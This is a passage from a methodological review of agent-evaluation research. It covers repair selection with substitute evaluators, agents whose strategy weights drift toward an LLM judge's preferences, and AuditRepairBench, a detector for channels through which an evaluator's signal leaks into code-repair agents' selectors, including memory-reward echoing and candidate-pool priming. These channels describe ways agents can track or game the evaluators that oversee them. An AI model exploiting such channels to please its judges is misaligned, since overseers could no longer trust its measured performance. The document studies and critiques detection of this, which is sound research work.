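For the main pools, Liao and Liang took the first 60 failures from new runs without checking whether any repair helped, which reduced the risk of favoring failures where substitutes choose badly. They also drew one step at random from the early, middle and late parts of each run before generating any candidates. However, they left out one ALFWorld task type that the 7B agent almost never solved, and they placed repairs only where enough steps remained to recover.

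The candidate repairs came from three language models, a planning program with access to hidden information, and a random draw. In WebShop they also included everything the agent could click. This mix keeps any one model from determining the choices, although in ALFWorld the planning program supplied the 7B agent's best repair in 86% of runs. With only the language models' candidates, the 14B model's loss was 0.20 [0.14, 0.27], so the result doesn't depend on the planning program.

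Liao and Liang wrote down the tests and thresholds before collecting the data, and all ten of the main tests passed after a correction for multiple testing. The plan was a dated internal document that was not publicly registered, so readers have to trust the dates. It does record some awkward results, including a wrong prediction about the successors and an inconclusive analysis that the paper does not use. In WebShop, a small trial showed that agents rarely earned the full reward, so they made average reward the main measure before the formal runs. That choice mattered a good deal, because the 14B model's loss falls from 0.073 to 0.030 [0.003, 0.058] if only full rewards are counted.

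If the same rollouts both picked a repair and scored it, the winner's curse would give matched selection an unfair advantage. Liao and Liang therefore used five of the deployed agent's ten rollouts per candidate to choose and the other five to score, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Five rollouts still give only a rough estimate for each candidate, so the average over 60 failures is much more reliable than the result for any one of them. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to identify the best recovery action in a single case. When the best action led by 6 percentage points, their test could almost never certify it as the winner, even with 512 runs per action.

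Liao and Liang also ran a positive control to check that their experiment could detect a selection loss if one existed. If no candidate helps, every evaluator's pick is equally useless and every selection loss is zero. They therefore required matched selection to beat random selection by a margin whose 90% interval lay entirely above 0.10, and all four main pools passed. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of GPT-5.6 Luna on 12 failed tasks. Two separate sets of runs agreed on the best recovery action 85.4% of the time, but every agreement came from comparisons where all the actions had failed, and the chosen actions later succeeded only 1.4% of the time.

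### Screened and unscreened failures

Liao and Liang had earlier screened the failures, building smaller pools from those where trial rollouts showed that some single-step repair helped. In ALFWorld, greedy replay lost 0.18 [0.10, 0.25] on the screened failures and 0.13 on the unscreened ones. The 14B model lost 0.29 [0.19, 0.40] and 0.25, respectively. The gap between screened and unscreened failures was much wider in the grid puzzle, where greedy replay lost 0.23 [0.15, 0.30] on the former and 0.05 [0.02, 0.08] on the latter.

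The screen removed only 16 of 94 failures in ALFWorld but 73 of 107 in the puzzle, which may explain much of that contrast. However, the screened and unscreened pools also differed in other ways. In ALFWorld, the screened pool had no candidates from language models, and matched selection used 15 rollouts per candidate instead of five. In the puzzle, the unscreened pool included types of failure that the screened pool left out, and matched selection again had fewer rollouts in the unscreened pool. Applying the screen to the unscreened pool, with the same candidates and rollouts, would better isolate the screen's effect.

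Canale and Soulis kept 62 of 124 failures, choosing those where the agent usually failed again on a fresh attempt and seldom recovered after a restart. This selection makes the effect of a repair easier to measure, but it limits the results to persistent failures. They did not require that a repair exist, and five of the 62 failures could not be fixed by any of the 13 models they tested.

### The pool that failed its positive control

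Liao and Liang also tested Qwen3.5-2B on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with Qwen3.5-4B as the substitute. Over 115 failed conversations, matched selection beat random selection by 0.099 [0.067, 0.133]. The lower end of that interval was below 0.10, so the pool was uninformative under their rule.

The losses were 0.016 [0.000, 0.033] for greedy replay and 0.026 [0.005, 0.048] for the 4B model. Both were statistically significant at the 5% level, so without the rule Liao and Liang could have reported two more confirmations. The 4B model's loss was about a quarter of the 0.099 that good selection gained. By the same measure, the 14B model's loss in ALFWorld was about a third. It is therefore unsafe to read the two losses either as confirmations or, because they are small, as evidence that the choice of evaluator hardly matters.

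The threshold was a judgment call. The 7B agent's WebShop pool passed with a lower bound of 0.128, so a threshold of 0.15 would have excluded it too.

### What remained their choice

The failures came from the agents, but Liao and Liang decided what could count as a repair. They changed one action at a time, so a failure that needs two changes together looks in their data as if it has no useful repair. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed failures in teams of agents and found that changing one event at a time missed repairs that need two changes.

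The range of options also affects the size of the loss. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used the same two small models in ALFWorld but limited the options to continuing, handing the task to an expert planner and quitting. Liao and Liang report that the rules learned on one model worked nearly as well on the other. This is plausible because an agent that hands over the task doesn't have to carry out the repair itself.

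All three main environments are text simulations that a program can restore exactly to any earlier step. Many real tasks don't allow this. For example, an agent can't unsend an email and try again. Both deployed agents are open models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger agents fail in different places, and the experiments don't show whether a substitute would hurt their performance more or less than it hurts that of these two.

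## Agents that adapt to an evaluator whose version changes

Each of Liao and Liang's evaluators picked repairs for runs that had already failed. An agent can also adapt to a judge while it works, by shifting toward the strategies that the judge favors. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a judge's preferences influence such an agent's choice of strategy. Liu's later papers call this influence evaluator preference coupling, whereas in *AuditRepairBench* coupling means a path from the evaluator into the selector within one run. Liu also claims in those later papers that an unannounced update to the judge can reverse a study's conclusion within weeks.

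### How the weights move

The agent has 11 strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task, such as to work step by step, cite evidence or explain by analogy. Each strategy has a weight, which is the probability that the agent draws it in a given round. The agent writes one answer with the drawn strategy and one with the step-by-step instruction, the fixed baseline, and the judge picks the better answer. If the drawn strategy wins, the agent multiplies its weight by 1.08, and if it loses, by 0.96. No weight may fall below 0.001, and the agent rescales them all to add up to 1 again.

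In a hypothetical example, three strategies start with a weight of 1/3 each, and the agent draws each one ten times in 30 rounds. Citing evidence wins all ten comparisons, self-criticism wins five and analogy wins none. Their weights are multiplied by 1.08¹⁰ = 2.16, 1.08⁵ × 0.96⁵ = 1.20 and 0.96¹⁰ = 0.66. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.17. The weights would drift faster in a real run, because the agent draws a strategy more often as its weight grows.

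A win adds more to a strategy's weight than a loss removes, so before rescaling, the weight tends to grow if the strategy wins more than about 35% of the time. Even a judge that picks winners at random will tend to raise the weight of whichever strategies the agent happens to draw. Liu simulated such a judge for 16 rounds, and the standard deviation of the weights reached 0.716 times their mean. With GPT-4o as the judge, it reached 1.464 times the mean.

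The printed rule can't have produced these figures. With GPT-4o judging, the step-by-step strategy ended with a weight of 0.484. Even if the agent had drawn that strategy in all 16 rounds and won every time, the printed rule would have raised its weight from 1/11 to only 0.26. Adding 0.08 after a win, instead of multiplying by 1.08, could produce the reported weight, so the program may have done that. Anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the paper alone would get different numbers.

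### The four phases and gamma

To see whether preferences learned on one kind of task affect another, Liu trains the agent in four phases:

1. Start from equal weights and train on text tasks, which gives the weights w_T.
2. Start from equal weights and train on visual tasks, which gives w_V.
3. Start from w_T and train on visual tasks, which gives w_T→V.
4. Start from w_V and train on text tasks, which gives w_V→T.

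The coupling coefficient compares the agent that saw text first with the one that saw only visual tasks:

γ_T→V = ‖w_T→V − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose visual training alone gives three strategies the weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and training on text first gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The difference has length 0.28 and w_V has length 0.62, so γ is 0.46. Liu calls coupling strong when γ is above 0.5.

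Besides their first type of task, the two agents differ in training length, since one has had 60 rounds and the other 30, and in the strategies they drew by chance. Liu ran a partial check with two rounds of training on the same type of task, and measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. The divergence was 0.049 for text followed by text and 0.119 for visual followed by visual. With Qwen3.7-plus, it was about 0.23 across task types, so roughly half of that could arise without any change of task.

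The "visual" tasks were also mostly text, such as describing how to compose a photograph. The strategies barely changed the content of the answers, and two answers written with the same strategy shared about as many words as two written with different strategies. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, concludes that the judges were probably responding to format and style.

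### Eight conditions and a reversal

That audit contains the 122 repetitions behind Liu's reference snapshot, a dated set of measurements that others can compare with their own. Eight conditions account for 112 of the repetitions. The other ten repetitions excluded the step-by-step strategy from the draw and still gave a γ of about 1.

| Judge | Runs at zero | Runs | γ, text to visual | γ, visual to text |
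|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 0% | 8 | 1.176 | 1.089 |
| GPT-4o, June | 100% | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o, June, equal win and loss steps | 100% | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, real images | 0% | 10 | 1.145 | 0.937 |
| DashScope (Alibaba), 30 rounds | 10% | 10 | 1.082 | 1.069 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 0% | 8 | 1.059 | 1.008 |
| Qwen-plus | 83% | 30 | 0.187 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek judging its own answers | 97% | 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 |

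With GPT-4o as the judge, all eight runs in May showed strong coupling, but eight runs in June with the same procedure and the same dated model name all showed exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, and that a paper reporting only the May runs would have been wrong within a month. The difference between the batches is far too large to be chance (p < 0.0001), but the significance test doesn't rule out a broken connection to the judge as the cause.

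### What a zero can mean

In *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier*, Liu (2026) surveys eleven conditions and adds a measure of strategy diversity, H, which is 1 when all strategies have equal weight and 0 when one strategy has all the weight. Four conditions with GPT-4o as the judge had γ = 0.000 and H = 1.000 in every run. Liu attributes these results to insufficient signal from the June version, whose judgments were either missing or unrelated to the agent's strategies.

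Missing judgments would affect the weights differently from unrelated ones. Unrelated judgments would act like coin flips, and the printed rule moves a weight after every win or loss, so 11 weights could not all be equal after 30 rounds. Equal weights suggest that no verdict reached the update. The gateway to the model may have returned errors, or the program may have failed to read the replies. A judge that always called a tie would have the same effect if the program skips ties. That would be a real change in the judge, but it would not show that the judge had no preferences.

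γ can also be 0 at the opposite extreme, when both routes end with the same strategy holding nearly all the weight. Liu gives this explanation for a 50-round test in which seven of ten runs had γ = 0. H would then be close to 0, which is a good reason to report H alongside γ.

Other results in the same papers also suggest that verdicts were missing. The audit excludes another GPT-4o test, in which the weights stayed even and accuracy was 0.0, as a "data artifact". On 27 June, Liu ran GPT-4o again through a different gateway, DMXAPI, and the coupling returned, with an average γ_T→V between 0.986 and 1.254 in three sets of runs. If an update had removed the coupling, that update must have been undone or have affected only the first gateway. Confusingly, the survey lists ten GPT-4o runs through DMXAPI with γ = 0.000.

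Liu reports in the first paper that the Qwen-plus experiment stopped after seven of 30 planned runs because the account ran out of credit. Five of the seven had non-zero coupling, averaging 1.119 and 0.988 in the two directions. Dividing the sums of those five by 30 gives 0.187 and 0.165, the averages in the table's Qwen-plus row. The 83% of runs listed with zero coupling therefore seem to include 23 that never took place, which would leave 99 real repetitions in the snapshot. Liu nevertheless cites this row as evidence that coupling disappears in larger samples.

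The DeepSeek result also looks doubtful. Only the first of its 30 runs was non-zero, and Liu interprets the rest as near-complete immunity when a model judges itself. The average H was 0.992, which matches 29 runs with perfectly even weights and one ordinary run at about 0.76. In a separate test of ten runs, DeepSeek's own verdicts concentrated the weights about as much as a coin flip would. All four rows with γ below 0.2 may therefore reflect failures of the instrument, although confirming this would require the raw replies.

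### Controls that would settle it

A positive control would use the same gateway and program to send the judge pairs with an obvious winner, such as a sound explanation of why the sky is blue and an off-topic paragraph. If the weights don't move, the measurement setup is broken and γ = 0 is uninformative. Liao and Liang's requirement that matched selection beat random selection served the same purpose. Logging how many verdicts arrived in each run would be an even simpler check.

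The full four-phase procedure also needs a run with a coin-flip judge, to show how large γ is when there is no preference. A working judge without preferences should score about the same, so a believable null result would be a small positive number rather than zero. In a related field, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter. It compared judges' apparent preference for their own answers with a baseline that used models of matched ability. On a set of math problems, the measured preference fell by an average of 98.76%, but on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU it remained significant for seven of 11 models.

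### A correlation from five conditions

The survey reports a correlation of −0.989 between γ and H, excluding the GPT-4o conditions. Only five points remain, three with γ around 1 and two with γ near zero, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two clusters. Among the three high-γ points alone, it is about −0.15. The two low points are the doubtful DeepSeek and Qwen-plus rows. If those rows mix evenly weighted runs (γ = 0, H = 1) with ordinary runs, the mixing alone would produce a strong negative correlation.

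Liu also infers a trade-off in which unbiased judges give noisy measurements. The noise measure, the standard deviation of a five-run average divided by its mean, was 2.42 for DeepSeek and 1.025 for Qwen-plus. One non-zero run in 30 would give 2.41, and five equal non-zero runs in 30 would give 1.00, so these figures mostly reflect the number of zeros.

### Labels for a moving judge

Liu proposes dating every measurement to account for silent updates. Each entry in the reference snapshot records the judge's version, the service address and the measurement date. A label of the form vX.Y-Z gives the protocol version, snapshot version and judge generation. Liu also recommends using judges from at least two model families and repeating the baseline monthly.

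This is sensible even if the GPT-4o reversal turns out to be a technical fault. Each value of γ applies to a particular set of strategies and tasks, and to the judge as it behaved on a certain day. A detector tested on one version may also fail on the next. But the label can't reveal an unannounced update. GPT-4o had the same version name in May and June, so only the date on the label would have differed, and only a new measurement could show that something had changed. Sending the judge the same few pairs with known winners each time would help show whether the judge or the rest of the system was responsible.

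### Asking the judge how sure it is

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, tests a remedy in which the judge gives a probability c that the drawn strategy's answer is better, and the agent adds 0.08 × (2c − 1) to that strategy's weight. The weight rises by 0.08 when c is 1, rises by 0.008 when c is 0.55, and stays the same when c is 0.5. About 31% of judgments fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ordinary procedure would have counted each of them as a full win or loss.

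With five runs per method, γ fell by 20% in the text-to-visual direction (0.924 to 0.744) and by 49% in the visual-to-text direction (1.580 to 0.806). Liu gives no confidence intervals. The paper names the judge as GLM5.2 in some places and GPT-4o in others, and elsewhere gives the reduction as 23 to 31%.

Part of the improvement occurs without confidence scores. When Liu made ordinary wins and losses move the weights equally, γ from visual to text fell to 1.024, leaving a 21% reduction for the new method. Smaller steps might explain some of that reduction. A fairer comparison would keep win-or-loss verdicts but shrink the steps to the same average size. A lower γ does not mean better answers, and the experiment did not measure whether the agent's work improved.

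### One author's results

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments. Liu acknowledges that all eleven conditions come from a single research group and calls for independent replication.

Liu's related studies also call for caution. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), one exploratory run suggested that a judge's preference for authoritative-sounding answers spreads through an agent's stored memories, with an effect of 11.45, but Liu reports that all 15 controlled repeats gave 0.00. A preference for long answers did spread in one older DeepSeek model, but not in two newer models. In *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), three agents judged one another, and the measured spread was greater with neutral instructions (1.498) than with instructions to prefer certain strategies (1.299). Liu attributes this to preferences built into the model the agents share. But the measure compares an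 agent's weights before and after feedback, so it counts any learning as contagion.

The 36 runs in the four strongly coupled conditions are the best evidence for the effect, since only one was zero and they cover several judges. The follow-ups Liu lists include a test with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that researchers can run on rented hardware, at an estimated cost of $50. No provider could update that judge during the study, and another group could run exactly the same version.

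## AuditRepairBench: testing beyond its authors' own cases

AuditRepairBench tests whether a detector can find coupling channels in agents that repair code. Hu and colleagues built its 80 core cases, which they call "surgery" cases, by altering coupling channels in the agents' source code. Their detector combines four methods of checking whether an evaluator's signal reaches the selector, and separated coupled from uncoupled cases with an AUROC of 0.96. They worry that this result "may only certify detection of coupling patterns the authors themselves designed".

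AuditRepairBench addresses this with four more tests. Three apply the detector to categories of channel kept apart from the surgery cases, to changes of winner unrelated to the evaluator, and to cases that two separate groups had found. The fourth checks whether the detector's scores predict how a leaderboard changes under other people's evaluators. How much each test adds depends largely on who chose the cases.

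### Failure limits set in advance

Hu and colleagues wrote down beforehand which results would count as failures and what they would do about them.

| What they measure | Failure limit | Consequence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the surgery cases | Below 0.85 | Withdraw the release | 0.96 |
| Agreement between rankings from the four methods and the combined detector (Kendall's tau) | Below 0.88 | Retire the combined detector | 0.92 or higher |
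| Correlation with later rank changes, all outside tests pooled | Below 0.60 | Call the main claims "indicative" | 0.69 |
| False alarms in any group of agents whose selectors the benchmark can observe well enough | Above 0.25 | Remove that group | 0.05 and 0.08 |

Only the surgery cases can trigger a withdrawal, but Hu and colleagues also judge other results against the 0.85 threshold. In 160 further cases, they changed an agent's inputs and watched its outputs without editing its code. The AUROC for these cases was 0.84, just below the threshold. They point out that it rises to 0.90 when they pool these cases with the 80 surgery cases.

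Pooling with easier cases would make most weak results look stronger. The 79 cases from the two separate groups had an AUROC of 0.83, and pooling them with the surgery cases would also give about 0.90.

### Five held-out categories

The held-out test uses 180 cases from public agent codebases, in five categories that Hu and colleagues chose. In three categories, the selector reads only one kind of signal: the judge's written reasons, its score, or the ranking scores it assigns to candidates. In the other two, the signal arrives through a tool's output or through the agent's memory after a delay. The benchmark already had several interventions that each remove one kind of signal from the selector's input, and the last column of the table shows which of them matches each category.

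| Category | Codebase | Cases | AUROC | False-positive rate | Existing intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons only | SWE-agent | 40 | 0.91 | 0.06 | Mask the reasons |
| Score only | OpenHands | 40 | 0.89 | 0.07 | Mask the verdict |
| Ranking scores only | Aider | 40 | 0.86 | 0.09 | Mask the ranking scores |
| Hidden tool feedback | Mixed | 30 | 0.88 | 0.08 | None |
| Delayed memory | Mixed | 30 | 0.84 | 0.11 | Remove the delayed memory |

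The pooled AUROC was 0.88, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.91. The interval for the surgery cases was 0.93 to 0.99, so the drop, which Hu and colleagues call mild, is probably real. Part of it may not be due to the new categories, because one of the four methods learned from some of the surgery cases.

This result makes it unlikely that the detector merely memorized the 80 surgery cases. It also shows the detector can work when the selector reads only one kind of signal.

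It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar channels. Four of the five categories, with 150 of the 180 cases, match interventions that the benchmark already had. Someone who builds a tool for masking a judge's reasons has already thought of a selector that reads them. Three of the categories also came from codebases that had supplied the surgery cases. By Reynolds's standard, the evidence supports only a claim about additional cases of familiar kinds in familiar agents.

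Hidden tool feedback is the closest to a new kind of case, because no existing intervention matches it. The detector's AUROC on it is 0.88, the same as the pooled figure, which is encouraging. But this is a single category of 30 cases, and the people who built the detector also devised it.

Delayed memory was the hardest category, with an AUROC of 0.84. This is below the withdrawal limit, but that limit does not apply to single categories. Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the time between the evaluator's output and the selector's decision.

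### Changes of winner with another cause

A detector could do well on all of these cases by flagging any agent whose choice is unstable. To test for this, Hu and colleagues made 120 negative controls, 30 for each of four interventions. They reordered the candidates, truncated the context, changed how long tools took to respond, or corrupted random parts of the agent's memory.

The detector raised false alarms in 7% of these cases, compared with 79% for a naive detector that flags any change of winner. Suppose 20 of 100 cases involve coupling and the detector catches 16 of them. It would also flag about six of the other 80, so roughly three in four of its alarms would be right. If the naive detector caught all 20, it would also flag about 63 of the others, and only about one in four of its alarms would be right.

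The 79% is a little odd, because Hu and colleagues say that all four interventions change the winner by construction, so a detector that flags every change should be wrong every time. Perhaps the winner stayed the same in about a fifth of the controls. Even if all the combined detector's false alarms came from the controls where it did change, its false alarm rate there would be only about 9%, so the conclusion would hold.

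False alarms were most common after memory corruption (10%) and least common after changes in tool timing (5%). Some of the memory alarms may be correct. If an agent stores old grades, random corruption could damage one and change the winner through a real coupling channel. Checking what the corruption overwrote would settle this.

These controls rule out a detector that responds to every kind of instability. They don't include the hardest case, in which the experimenter does remove the evaluator's signal but the winner changes because the selector handles the missing signal poorly.

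Another result suggests this could matter. In about 4% of cases, the intervention noticeably changed the meaning of other material the agent was using. The false-positive rate in those cases was 18%, compared with 4% elsewhere. A useful extra control would remove unrelated text of the same length as the judge's comments from the selector's input. If that changed the winner as often as removing the comments did, the comments themselves would probably not be the cause.

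### Two groups that had not seen the detector

For the independent-discovery test, two groups of annotators, organizationally separate from the detector's developers, searched for coupling patterns without knowing how the detector worked. They found 79 cases. Hu and colleagues then ran the frozen detector on these cases and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.83.

This is better evidence than the held-out categories, because the groups had never seen the detector and so could not choose cases to suit it, and the developers could not adjust it to the cases. The result makes it hard to argue that the detector works only on examples its developers selected.

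However, Hu and colleagues selected the groups. People who know the same agents and have read the same papers may look in the same places, even if they work for different organizations. Hu and colleagues plan to name the groups' institutions in the final version, which will make the separation easier to judge.

AuditRepairBench also describes the groups as non-adversarial, meaning nobody asked them to defeat the detector. Blinding limits the test too, because a group that doesn't know how a detector works can't target its weak points. A third group with full access to the detector could look for channels it misses. Its cases wouldn't be representative of average performance, but they would show how the detector fails.

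### Three new kinds of channel

The groups found three kinds of channel that were absent from the original surgery cases.

In *memory-reward echoing*, the selector reads a reward that the agent saved from an earlier call to the evaluator. For example, a judge might score a patch for Monday's bug at 0.9, and the agent saves that score with a description of the patch. On Tuesday the selector has eight new patches and picks the one that most resembles the saved patch. The judge hasn't scored any of the new patches, but its earlier score still affects the choice.

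In *candidate-pool priming*, the evaluator affects which candidates are available. Suppose a filter discards every patch that the judge scores below 0.6, leaving five of the eight, and the selector receives the filter's threshold. The selector could then choose among those five without seeing any scores, but a different judge might have left it a different set.

*Verdict-entropy leakage* gives the selector a measure of how evenly the evaluator's verdicts were split. If a judge reads a patch ten times and accepts it five times, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. If it accepts the patch nine times, or only once, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The selector can therefore respond to the judge's uncertainty without information about which verdict was more common.

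Some of these channels are closer to the original design than others. Memory-reward echoing resembles the delayed-memory category, for which the benchmark already had an intervention. Verdict entropy is related to the judge's confidence, which Hu and colleagues had already recorded as a signal that selectors read.

Candidate-pool priming looks like the most original of the three. Blinding keeps the candidates fixed, so it can't bring back patches that a filter discarded earlier. In the version the groups found, the filter's threshold still reaches the selector, so there is something to detect there. An agent that discards patches and passes nothing about the filter to the selector would be a harder test.

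There is separate evidence that these channels affect rankings. Hu and colleagues patched a different agent system to block each channel and measured how far that system moved on the leaderboard when the evaluator changed.

| Channel blocked | Lines of code | Places moved before | Places moved after | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-reward echoing | 27 | 3.4 | 1.3 | −0.3% |
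| Candidate-pool priming | 34 | 4.5 | 1.7 | −0.5% |
| Verdict-entropy leakage | 21 | 3.9 | 1.5 | −0.1% |

Blocking a randomly chosen channel in another system reduced its movement only from 4.1 to 3.8 places. The new channels therefore seem to have real effects, although each was tested in only one system and the systems came from four open-source codebases.

### One score for old and new channels together

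Hu and colleagues say their detector finds the three new types, but the AUROC of 0.83 covers all 79 cases, and they give no separate figure for the new types. A detector could reach 0.83 while doing very badly on them.

When every coupled case is compared with the same uncoupled cases, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the different types, weighted by their share of the coupled cases. Suppose the detector scores 0.88 on familiar channels, as it did on the held-out categories, and only guesses on new ones, which gives 0.5. If 13% of the coupled cases are new, the pooled figure is

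0.87 × 0.88 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.83.

If the detector scored 0.96 on familiar channels, as it did on the surgery cases, and only guessed on the new types, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.83 with new types making up 28% of the coupled cases. The detector may well do better than guess on the new types, but the pooled AUROC can't show this. Separate AUROCs for familiar channels and new types would help, even with wide intervals.

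The 0.83 result is also below the 0.85 limit. This doesn't break the withdrawal rule, which covers the surgery cases. But Hu and colleagues cite the same limit to support the held-out result, and by that standard the independent cases fall short.

AuditRepairBench tests whether 79 cases were enough by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the set. Over 100 draws of 40 cases, the AUROC averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and it barely changed with larger samples. The paper concludes that it had enough cases.

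Some of this stability is automatic, because a sample of 60 shares most of its cases with the full set and a sample of 79 is the full set. The samples can still give a rough margin of error. If random halves of a set vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error for the whole set is also about 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.89.

That overlaps with the interval of 0.85 to 0.91 for the held-out categories. Detection was clearly worse on both sets than on the surgery cases, but the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 could be chance, so it is too early to say that performance falls further when outsiders choose the cases.

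A stable AUROC also gives no evidence about channels that neither group found. It might have settled just as quickly if both groups had collected only agents that read scores from their prompts.

### Would template matching have collapsed?

Hu and colleagues also contrast the gradual decline in AUROC, from 0.96 to 0.88 and then to 0.83, with "the collapse expected from template matching". A template matcher here is one that recognizes only the patterns it was built around.

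AuditRepairBench did not run a template matcher on the independent cases. It compared the detector with simpler methods only on the negative controls and on predicting changes in rank. A template matcher might have scored 0.55 on the 79 cases, which would support the paper's argument, or 0.80, which would undermine it.

In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied how to detect a different problem, in which a shopping agent claims that its chosen product has a property the evidence about that product doesn't support. They tested their detector and existing methods on the same held-out claims, so readers can see how much the new detector added. Its AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.829 for the strongest existing method.

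Simple matchers do sometimes perform much worse on new material. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) used a word list to detect hedging and hearsay in sentences. Kwon wrote a set of test phrases, then added forty terms to catch those the list missed. Recall, the share of relevant phrases that the list caught, rose from 25% to 92% on that set. The expanded list caught only two of 14 similar phrases written afterwards (14%).

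A similar list for negation transferred well, with 94% recall on documents that Kwon had not used for tuning. Kwon attributes this to English having few ways of saying "not" but an open-ended number of ways of expressing doubt. Coupling channels look more like expressions of doubt, since two groups found three unlisted kinds among only 79 cases. If so, the recall of a detector that relied on a list of channels could collapse on new cases.

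But one of the detector's four methods could work for a signal that nobody has named, because it masks part of the selector's input and measures how much the selector's output changes. This is a good reason to expect some generalization, although it still needs testing.

The size of the decline isn't conclusive either. In medicine, *Risk Models to Predict Chronic Kidney Disease and Its Progression* reviewed tests of existing risk models on new populations. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.20 to +0.06, so a loss of 0.13, from 0.96 to 0.83, would not be unusual. One risk score's AUROC stayed at its original 0.88 in one test and fell to 0.71 in another. Results on one set of outside cases may therefore be a poor guide to results on the next.

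The missing baseline would take little work to add, because the 79 cases already exist. It could flag an agent whenever the selector's input contains a score, a written reason, a ranking score or a remembered grade in the formats used in the surgery cases. Reporting the four detection methods separately would also help. If the method that masks inputs did well on the new channels and the baseline did not, the argument would be much more convincing.

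### Predicting rank changes under other evaluators

In the last test, Hu and colleagues use the detector's scores to predict how far each system will move when something about the evaluation changes, rather than to determine whether a particular agent has a coupling channel. They then compare predicted and actual movement using Spearman's correlation.

| What changed | Systems | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
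| The benchmark's own protocol | 20 | 0.76 |
| Evaluators that two other teams built to a template from Hu and colleagues | 20 | 0.71 |
| Systems selected after the protocol was frozen | 12 | 0.68 |
| Five public community evaluators | 20 | 0.65 |
| Other coding platforms | 28 | 0.62 |

The community evaluators matter most because other people designed them, without a template from the benchmark's authors. The five include a code-similarity measure and a judge that reads execution traces. Their individual correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.66. Hu and colleagues still chose which five to use, but the result makes it less likely that the scores predict movement only under evaluators Hu and colleagues designed themselves.

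AuditRepairBench describes its correlation of 0.65 as weak to moderate and says it explains about 42% of the variance. The reported interval of 0.59 to 0.71 looks too narrow. With 20 independent systems, a correlation of 0.65 would normally have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.85, and an interval as narrow as the reported one would require several hundred systems. Using five evaluators doesn't solve this, because all five score the same 20 systems.

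Such a correlation is also indirect evidence about coupling, because systems without a coupling channel change rank too. A simpler predictor measured how much the systems' ranks varied when six judges scored them at the start. Its correlation in the pooled outside tests was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the detector, so most of the predictive power was available without looking inside any selector.

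The detector's advantage was larger when the type of evaluator changed (0.10) than when the agents' tools or programming interfaces changed (0.04), as the theory predicts. This pattern fits a detector that responds to evaluator signals, but the small number of systems makes the comparison uncertain.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on how much of the selector's input the benchmark can observe. For the 12 systems where it could observe at least 90%, the correlation was 0.74. For the eight systems between 80% and 90%, it was 0.58, below the 0.60 limit that Hu and colleagues set for the pooled result, but eight systems are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.58 from zero. For systems whose selectors the benchmark could not observe well enough, the correlation was 0.44, and Hu and colleagues advise treating those results as indicative only.

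### What Hu and colleagues claim, and how the benchmark will grow

Hu and colleagues acknowledge these limits fairly openly, saying that the benchmark "does not certify mechanisms" and that in outside settings its score is a diagnostic indicator, not a definitive classification. They restrict the main leaderboard to the 20 of 60 systems whose selectors they can observe well enough. This excludes closed commercial agents and those that work mainly through graphical interfaces.

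This restriction is reasonable, but it limits what the independent cases can show. The detector needs access to the selector's input, so even a perfect result on those cases would be weak evidence about agents that don't expose it. Hu and colleagues propose software adapters that would make more agents observable.

AuditRepairBench has also added the three new channels to its list of known types. Future versions of the detector can learn from them, so testing those versions on unfamiliar channels will require finding new ones. The maintenance plan calls for at least 40 new surgery cases every six months, and a public kit lets outside groups contribute some of them.

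The kit's acceptance rules could undo part of this work. A contribution must reach an AUROC of at least 0.85 on 20 validation cases, cause little damage to other parts of the agent, and show good agreement between two reviewers. If the AUROC comes from the existing detector, the rule will reject the cases on which that detector performs poorly. A set as hard as the 79 independent cases, where the AUROC was 0.83, would probably not qualify. Accepting cases on the other two criteria alone would keep the detector from influencing which cases are later used to test it.

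## Whether separate teams miss different things

Two outside groups searched for coupling channels for Hu and colleagues. Using two groups helps most if they missed different channels, because if both missed the same ones, the second group supplied more cases but little new coverage.

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Its advocates hoped the versions would fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input would not make another's failure on it more likely.

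### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

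Knight and Leveson ran the students' 27 programs on one million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on fewer than 1% of the cases.

If the programs failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations above that figure. Three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one test, but they did so on 704. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

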